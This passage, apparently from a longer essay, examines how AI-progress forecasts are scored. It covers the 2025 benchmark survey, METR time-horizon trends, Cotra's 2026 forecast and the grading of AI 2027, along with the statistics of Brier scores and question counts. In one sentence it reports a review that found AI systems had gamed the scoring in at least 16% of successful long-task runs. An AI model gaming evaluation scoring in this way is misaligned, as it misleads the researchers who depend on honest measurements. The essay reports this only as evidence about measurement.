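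The benchmark forecasts were good. A common measure of this is the *skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's error. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches the baseline. With the best score reported by the end of 2024 as the baseline, the median forecasts had a skill of 0.96 on FrontierMath, 0.94 on RE-Bench, 0.74 on OSWorld, 0.46 on Cybench and 0.23 on SWE-bench Verified.

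But a forecast of "no change" is easy to beat in a field that moves this fast. The statistical forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues are a harder baseline because they extended past trends on three of the same benchmarks. They were slightly closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified (missing by 6 points, against the survey's 7) and on Cybench (16 against 20). The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, but the statistical forecast there was for a basic setup. Overall, the respondents did about as well as a trend forecast, as did the combined forecast in the 2022 tournament.

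Respondents were worst at predicting revenue, which ended the year at almost twice the level they expected. Some also gave 80% intervals for their forecasts. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had better data to extrapolate from for benchmarks than for AI's effects on the wider world.

### What went wrong with the questions

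The survey was carefully designed, but it still shows how much can go wrong with forecasts over thirteen months. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about halfway through the survey. On the leaderboard, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, already higher than the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

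The survey's almost perfect forecast of 40% on FrontierMath combines forecasts from these two groups. Epoch AI reports that the median before o3 was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The overall figure would have been different if o3 had arrived a week earlier or later. OpenAI also measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%, and Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave no more than about 19%.

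Two of the starting scores given to respondents were out of date. For Cybench, one of the two, the organisers gave the record as 35% because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and applying the same multiple to the December figure gives about $22 billion. The outdated number could therefore account for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in the year and many respondents had assumed it would rise two- to threefold.

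In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the risk framework behind four of the questions. It had already reported medium risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, so the organisers could settle those two questions. The new framework dropped persuasion, so they annulled that question. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. The final results instead count it as a yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

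With the weapons question included, the median risk forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the organisers had annulled the question as planned, the score would have been 0.14.

Epoch AI first published the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The benchmark also changed. Its maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change at any time.

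### A panel that events keep overtaking

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel includes over 330 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the results came out, so AI had made five years of expected progress almost at once. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had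 solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a system could plausibly solve five if its true success rate were anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question still resolves at 33% or more, because it is based on the recorded score.

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The highest figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year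 and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

The experts had in effect extended the old long-run trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues had measured for 2019 to early 2025. With the 131-day doubling time METR had published in January, 1.5 hours would have become nearly 6 by December.

Their longer-range forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings beyond the 3.4-hour median for 2026, so each later doubling would take well over two years. The two medians may come from different people, so it might be that no single expert expected this slowdown. But Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the 50% horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, and the 80% horizon would have to follow a very different trend for the experts'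 2030 date to be right.

New systems have repeatedly arrived while forecasters were still answering. In 2022 the superforecasters' first answers gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt says this was because they missed Minerva, which scored 50.3% that summer. o3 arrived in the middle of the 2025 survey, and Claude Mythos Preview arrived near the end of the panel's survey in 2026. A survey that stays open for weeks therefore needs a date for each answer as well as for the whole survey, so that readers can tell whether a forecaster predicted a jump or had already read about it.

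### Forecasting the rules instead of the technology

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance of this happening by 2030.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, gave a 40% chance by 2030 but only 2% by 2027. He had read the institute's rules, which require that at least two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count in 2027, so he could put his forecast close to zero, which he said would "reflect well on my Brier score".

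He was right about the rules, and later events showed that his forecast had little to do with mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Because of the two-year wait, the solution cannot count before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score almost perfectly. Somebody who gave 2% because they thought AI was decades away from such a proof would get the same score, so we can't use it to judge which of them understood AI better.

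### How many questions it takes

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but small differences in skill show up only over many questions. The expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error, so a forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses only $0.1^2$, or 0.01.

Luck on a single question is much larger than that. When the event happens, the forecaster who said 70% beats the one who said 60% by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, they lose by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The event happens 70% of the time, so the average advantage is

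$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

The standard deviation of the advantage is $0.2\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.092, nine times its average. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. The usual formula for the number of independent questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 660$$

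We can also see this without the scores. The two forecasters tie if exactly 65% of the events happen, so a test of which one is better has to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 65%. Showing only that 60% was the wrong probability is easier and would take about 180 questions.

Telling two forecasters apart takes far fewer questions when their forecasts differ more. If one says 70% and the other 30%, about 41 questions are enough. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions, which was enough to identify someone who was badly wrong throughout but too few to rank forecasters of similar skill. With 38 independent questions, the forecaster who says 60% would still finish ahead of the one who says 70% nearly a quarter of the time. The tournament found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts, which is unsurprising with so few questions and doesn't mean that they are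 equally good.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to supply enough questions. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about world events in a few days in autumn 2025, and other agents resolved them in January. An expert checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that the automatic resolver had made four errors. Three of the 100 needed annulling, an estimated rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody has found a way to write 1,499 separate questions about AI progress, because there are too few benchmarks and a handful of companies set most of the records.

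Small samples also make it easy to confuse "no significant difference" with "no difference". The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, and *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' result on these rests on only 57 questions, which carry as much weight as 521 questions generated from data series. An important gap could easily go undetected in 57 questions. The institute lists overlapping confidence intervals among its caveats, and adds that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024.

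Leaderboards have the opposite problem, because someone always comes first, even if only by luck. In the 2025 survey, which had 413 entrants, Ajeya Cotra came third and Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth. If all the entrants had been equally skilled and their luck independent, the winner's expected score would still have been about 3 standard errors above average, by the formula for the best of $N$ worthless models. A high place in one year is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a second high place would be much stronger evidence.

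### Five benchmarks are fewer than five tests

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but benchmark questions are not. A new model that is better at programming is usually better at mathematics too, so one release can raise the record on several benchmarks. If forecasters did not expect the release, their forecasts will be too low on all of them.

Suppose that the errors on $n$ questions have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$, whereas for independent questions it would be $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$. The number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average is therefore

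$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five benchmarks with a correlation of $r = 0.6$ count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent questions. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, since twenty would count as 1.6 and no number could count as more than $1/r$, or about 1.7. With one such survey a year, and assuming the years were independent, collecting the equivalent of 660 independent questions would take over four centuries.

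The 0.6 is an illustration. Epoch AI says that results on the survey's five benchmarks are "quite correlated", perhaps because they all reflect one general ability, but gives no figure. The forecast errors also need not be as correlated as the results. In 2025 the median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exact on two other benchmarks. Because the errors varied in size and direction, the five benchmarks may have been worth more than 1.5 tests, but one year of data is too little to estimate how much more.

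In 2022 the errors on the four AI questions were clearly correlated. If the outcomes had been independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have given them an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% in only about 1 in 1,000 tournaments, and as low as the experts' 24.6% in about 1 in 25. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the four questions would amount to a single test, and the chances would be about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. With a correlation of 0.6, four questions are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, which is much closer to one test than to four.

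The superforecasters' record on AI in 2022 looks bad, but it may reflect a single mistake. They underestimated how quickly language models would improve, and all four questions depended on that. The experts' lead is even weaker evidence, since anyone who leaned towards faster progress would have beaten the superforecasters on every question. A year earlier, different forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were also too low on MATH and MMLU, which suggests the underestimate was widespread. But that evidence is not fully independent, because the questions concerned the same two benchmarks and the same generation of models.

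The same discount applies to the accurate forecasts for 2025. Respondents who guessed the general pace of progress correctly, even by luck, would have been roughly right on most of the benchmarks. Having 421 respondents gives a more precise estimate of what people believed, but it doesn't fix this problem, because they were all predicting the same few events. For example, Epoch AI's coverage figure for RE-Bench rests on 149 intervals, all tested against the single score of 1.13.

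### Accuracy now and beliefs about the long run

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks to humanity by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This matters because people often want to use a short-term record to decide whose long-term views to trust.

Noise in the accuracy scores would make any real correlation with people's long-run views look weaker. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. With 169 participants, the tournament should still have revealed a strong correlation, but it could well have missed a modest one, particularly one limited to AI, since most of the questions used to measure accuracy were not about AI.

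The 2025 survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, where higher is better, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059. This difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI's test found it well within chance ($p = 0.39$). One unexpected release in December could have reversed even a significant result, because the test treats respondents as a sample but the benchmark results as fixed.

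The median survey respondent expected human-level machines in 2030, and the benchmark forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project says this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" is needed because respondents who expected later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning supports their dates too.

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about when machines will replace human workers, if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle their disagreement. Questions that the two sides answer differently would be more useful. Revenue may be one, although the 2025 respondents underestimated it despite being unusually confident about AI.

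Some questions of that kind will resolve in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts had the better view will rise ninefold. If he doesn't, which both groups thought more likely, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or less than 1.1.

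## Trend and scenario forecasts held to their dates

Unlike most survey answers, three well-known forecasts of AI progress came with their reasoning, so readers can check the curves behind them as well as the numbers. All three draw on METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend line in March 2025. In April, the AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario along with a forecasting model that used the same trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year.

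### METR's line after March 2025

Kwa and colleagues calculated that a naive extension of their trend would reach 167 hours, a working month, between late 2028 and early 2031. In the abstract, they predict more loosely that if the results carry over to real software work, AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, by March 2030. They also noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

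An error in the height of the trend line changes a forecast of this kind less than one might expect. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to make up the difference, which would take about two years at seven months each. Even with an error of that size, the forecast was therefore that in under a decade AI would do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

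The trend line in the table starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 and doubles every 212 days. The comparison is approximate because METR's fitted line may not pass exactly through that point. The tasks also changed between estimates. The first two estimates come from the original suite, the third from the January 2026 suite, and the last from the November tasks.

| System | Date | Line | METR's estimate | Estimate divided by line |
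|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 |
| Best public system | November 2026 | 7.8 hours | 27 hours | 3.5 |

In August 2025 METR's line still looked reasonable. ryan_greenblatt wrote that month that there had been fairly compelling arguments for expecting a horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5 came much closer to METR's line. By early 2026 the line was clearly too slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January suite, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Kinniment and colleagues also measured a doubling time of about 3.6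 months in November, so the slowdown had not shown up yet.

The line would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, about a year late. Getting from 27 hours to a working month takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in September 2027, and even at the old seven-month pace it would get there around June 2028. Both dates fall before METR's range begins. For the range to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to almost nine months. The looser forecast, "within five years", would come true in all of these cases because it sets no earliest date.

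The trend line was still far more accurate than assuming no change. It missed November's 27 hours by 1.8 doublings, while a forecast that the record would stay at 59 minutes would have missed by 4.8. That gives the trend line a skill score of about 0.63.

### Cotra's 24 hours

In a January 14 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon "reported as of Dec 31, 2026". Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. At her 80th percentile, she thought the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. METR therefore might not be able to score outcomes in the top fifth of her forecast. She knew that METR would have to write new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and said she wasn't thinking too hard about how that would change the suite.

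She started from Claude Opus 4.5, which held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. By her reckoning, the long-run trend would take that to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case recent progress was faster. Here is the same starting figure extended to December 31 at four doubling times that METR has published:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon on December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
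| Since 2019, original paper | 212 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, January suite | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024, January suite | 89 days | 110 hours |

METR published the last two doubling times about two weeks after Cotra's forecast.

On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative". METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, "if we could measure this".

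If November's 27 hours is still the record on December 31, the frozen January median will have missed by less than a fifth of a doubling. The revised guess from March, counted as exactly 100 hours, will have missed by 1.9 doublings.

But the two forecasts are about different quantities. In January, Cotra predicted what METR would report, while in March she guessed what METR would find if it had enough long tasks of the sorts in its software suite. A report of 27 hours on new tasks settles the January forecast if we accept those tasks, but it leaves the March guess open.

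The choice of suite could also reverse the result. The January suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could use it to show that AI had passed Cotra's 20th percentile, but not to determine whether her January median of 24 hours or her March guess of 100 was closer. We can instead try to estimate the best system's time horizon on that suite. If February's estimate of 12 hours was right and the horizon then grew at the November rate, it would have reached about 68 hours. That is 1.5 doublings above the January median and only 0.6 below the March guess. The two forecasts would be equally close, measured in doublings, at 49 hours.

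Neither starting figure is reliable enough to settle this. If the human timings for the November tasks could be off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true figure behind the 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The 12-hour estimate may be too high. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a review of the January suite's tasks longer than eight hours found that AI systems had gamed the scoring in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

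Cotra's original forecast required horizons to double every 5.7 months, from 4.8 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Her revised forecast required them to double every 3.5 months, from 12 hours in February to 100, which is almost exactly the rate that METR measured in November. So the revision seems to have had the better growth rate, and the original forecast the better level on the tasks that METR ended up using.

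The year also has a few weeks left. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours on November 20 becomes 35 by December 31, still inside Cotra's range and closer to 24 than to 100. Reaching 49 hours would take about three months' progress in six weeks. A single release could produce that jump, but METR would have to publish the estimate in time, and it warns that it may measure a system only some time after release, or not at all.

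A very capable system might not get a time horizon at all. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR judged the system to be roughly on trend but had no new horizon to report. Cotra's forecast uses the word "reported", which makes it easier to score but also makes it depend on whether METR can write hard enough tasks.

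### The curves behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, with figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and much else. A separate model used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could handle tasks long enough for the job, allowing for AI to speed up AI research. The other forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for the differences between that benchmark and real work at an AI company.

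The most disputed part of the first method was *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of its predecessor. Infinitely many doublings then take only

$$T + Tr + Tr^2 + \dots = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

months. If $T$ is 5 and $r$ is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The AI Futures Project gave this kind of growth a 45% weight.

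In June 2025, a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that many different curves fit METR's past data about equally well, so the data gave little support to the curve that mattered most. The forecasters agreed. Lifland admitted that he had probably tuned parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to, and that having so many parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

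Titotal also ran the model backwards. A superexponential curve implies that earlier doublings were slower. With the figures above, the ten doublings before today would have taken 93 months, against 70 months at a steady seven months each. If METR's data show that they took about 70 months, the curve doesn't fit the past. Titotal found that the model's curves matched the recorded time horizons poorly. In the model, the total pace of research also grows exponentially as AI improves, so running it backwards makes past research implausibly slow. People did most of that research without AI's help, and their contribution doesn't shrink to nothing in earlier years.

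Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the poor results came largely from a bug. After they fixed it, the superexponential curve matched the past much better, though the plain exponential matched it worse. They also said they had been lucky, because they hadn't run this test before publishing. Because the superexponential curve passed only after they repaired the code, the test was in-sample, and the improvement is only weak support for the curve.

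Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those prompted by titotal and another reviewer and a few of the authors' own, moved the first method's median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each of the two critics $500.

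They still defended superexponential growth, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, which doubling at a steady rate never reaches. Titotal answered that the curve implies absurdly fast progress near the end. With the model's median parameters, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time for developers to add much computing power or data. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to do one 1,000-year task.

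The argument from infinite horizons is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but not by any particular date. The shorter doubling times since 2024 don't show that the bend has begun, because a one-off change of pace, like the one Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived, would also produce them.

### Grading the scenario

A forecast can turn out to be accurate even if its model is badly supported. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) concluded that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In a later note, they wrote that preliminary analysis suggested 75% as of July 2026.

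Their pace multiplier is 1 when progress keeps up with the scenario and 0.5 when it is half as fast. For a prediction with a date, we can calculate it like this:

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario allowed for reaching a level}}{\text{time it really took}}$$

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario forecast that leading valuations would reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after six months, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the forecast pace.

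SWE-bench Verified scores did not reach the predicted level in time, so to estimate the pace of progress we have to assume a path between the starting score and the prediction. In the scenario, scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Assuming a straight path, progress was 2.5/13, or 0.19, of the predicted pace. But a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the record at the time of publication at about 64%. From that starting score, AI gained 10.5 of the 21 points it needed, or 0.50 of the predicted pace. The two starting scores may reflect different scaffolding, and the grader has to choose one.

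For METR's 80% time horizon, the grade depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed. The figure is 0.66 against the curve on the graph that the AI Futures Project shared, which contained an error. A commenter on tdo's page read that graph as predicting about 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo published both grades. The fairer grade for the frozen forecast is 0.66, because readers had seen only the faulty curve in April 2025, while 1.04 grades the forecast that the AI Futures Project had meant to publish.

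The method of averaging also affects the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories first, and their displayed averages ranged from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse indicator. In an invented example, four predictions about computing power have a pace of 0.95, two about benchmarks have 0.60, and one about AI's effect on research has 0.20. Averaging the three categories gives 0.58. Averaging all seven predictions gives 0.74, because computing power counts four times, and the median is 0.95.

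Grouping the predictions is reasonable, since several predictions about computing power are hardly separate tests. But the scenario's authors chose the method after seeing the results, and the choice matters a good deal. The scenario's "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027. We can stretch the timeline by dividing the time from April 2025 to each event by the pace.

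| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the 65% version themselves, then moved its dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Although the highest and lowest averages summarise the same predictions, their dates for the start of the takeoff differ by almost a year, and their dates for its end differ by 17 months.

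The set of predictions changed too. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. One of these, for SWE-bench, had been among the scenario's clearest misses. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but they should be kept when judging the scenario as a forecast. Part of the rise from 65% may come from leaving them out.

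One low grade partly reflected a revised starting point. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. Its authors later decided that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they thought, so by the end of the year the speed-up had reached only about the level they had originally assumed for the beginning. They correctly count this as being behind schedule, but much of the error came from misjudging the situation at the time they published.

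Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. But the scenario's curve was a forecast of METR's measure, not of internal company work, so these gaps don't show that it was wrong. Naam's figures are better evidence on whether a long time horizon on METR's tasks carries over to messier jobs, which Kwa and colleagues had made an explicit condition of their own forecast.

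### Longer, then shorter

Readers often took the scenario's dates for its authors' median forecast. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because the distribution has a long tail. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year a smaller chance, and the years after 2027 a combined 55%, the median falls after 2027 even though 2027 is the most likely year.

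The difference can change whether progress is graded as slow or fast. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding around the end of 2027. That pace is slower than the scenario but, unless progress slows down later, faster than Lifland's median required.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later over the rest of 2025. By the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032, even though this milestone is probably easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

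In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines again, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The reasons included METR's January suite, results from new systems, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo cut that estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. The first three reasons rest on measurements that outsiders can check, while the lower time horizon requirement is a judgement.

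The August update shortened the forecasts only slightly. It also added two new ways to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The time-horizon method had a serious weakness, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The largest change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, one able to replace a company's whole human research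 staff, to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

By their calculation, this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Counting from April 2025, the pace on that measure would be about 1.25 times the scenario's, although AI's effect on research had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions in February. But the outcome is itself an estimate with a wide range, and Newsroom America describes METR's study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check it as they could a benchmark score.

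The new forecast also relies on a kind of fitting, because the forecasters kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and the date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Even Kokotajlo's August version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the result comes from combinations of assumptions that he had considered unlikely in August. Updating this way may be the right response to surprising evidence, but the surprise could also mean that the model is missing something. Lifland and colleagues explored several explanations for the failure and reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

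### Updating and replacing

A forecaster who learns something new should *update* the forecast by making a new one with its own date. The old forecast is still judged against what happens. Cotra updated hers seven weeks after making it, and the AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts repeatedly, in both directions. The project keeps a dated blog post for each change, so anyone can look up what it predicted and when.

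*Replacing* a forecast means scoring the new number as if it had been the forecast all along. This makes forecasters look better than they are, because a prediction gets easier as its deadline approaches. Somebody who revised a forecast of METR's record every week would be almost exactly right on December 30, but we would learn nothing about how well they could predict it a year ahead. Replacing can also hide a good forecast. If Cotra had overwritten her forecast of 24 hours in March, nobody could now compare it with METR's 27 hours.

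One way to score a forecaster who updates is to weight each forecast by how long it stood. Cotra's January forecast stood for 50 days, and her March guess will have stood for 301 by the end of the year. If the answer is 27 hours, her average miss is 1.6 doublings, far worse than for the January forecast alone. If the answer is 68 hours, her average miss is 0.7 doublings, about half that of the January forecast. This method rewards good revisions and penalizes bad ones, but it still requires a decision about which suite counts.

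The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is already frozen, but it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. According to the August update, some of the group's earlier forecasts made the same assumption and others the opposite, so their medians from before and after that update aren't fully comparable. In the November post, the group also urges the industry to pause or slow down. If companies do, and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, somebody will have to judge whether they slowed down enough to void the forecast, because the post gives no figure for "substantial".

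## Does a successful prediction count for more than a good fit?

If METR's record on December 31 is close to 24 hours, Cotra's forecast of January 2026 will have been a success. Someone who fits a curve in January 2027 will be able to match the same measurement just as closely, but most people would find Cotra's forecast more impressive. The case for preferring frozen forecasts to fits has five premises:

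1. A good fit supports a rule less if its author could have chosen the rule to suit the data.
2. Freezing a forecast takes that choice away.
3. The forecast doesn't change the outcome.
4. Success on next year's measurements tells us something about distant milestones.
5. The answer comes in time to be useful.

All five need qualifying, and the fourth is the weakest.

### The same curve, before and after

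One S-shaped curve passes within 0.2 of every parcel count from 2021 to 2026. It levels off just above 24, so it predicts 24 parcels a minute in June 2028, while the engineer's line predicts 31. Suppose one of her colleagues drew this curve in 2020, before the first count, and another drew it in December 2026, after seeing all six. Do the counts give us more reason to believe the first colleague than the second?

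Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Colin Howson. It seems obvious that the first colleague's success should count for more, but both drew the same curve, and it seems absurd to need an author's biography to judge a theory. The dispute goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

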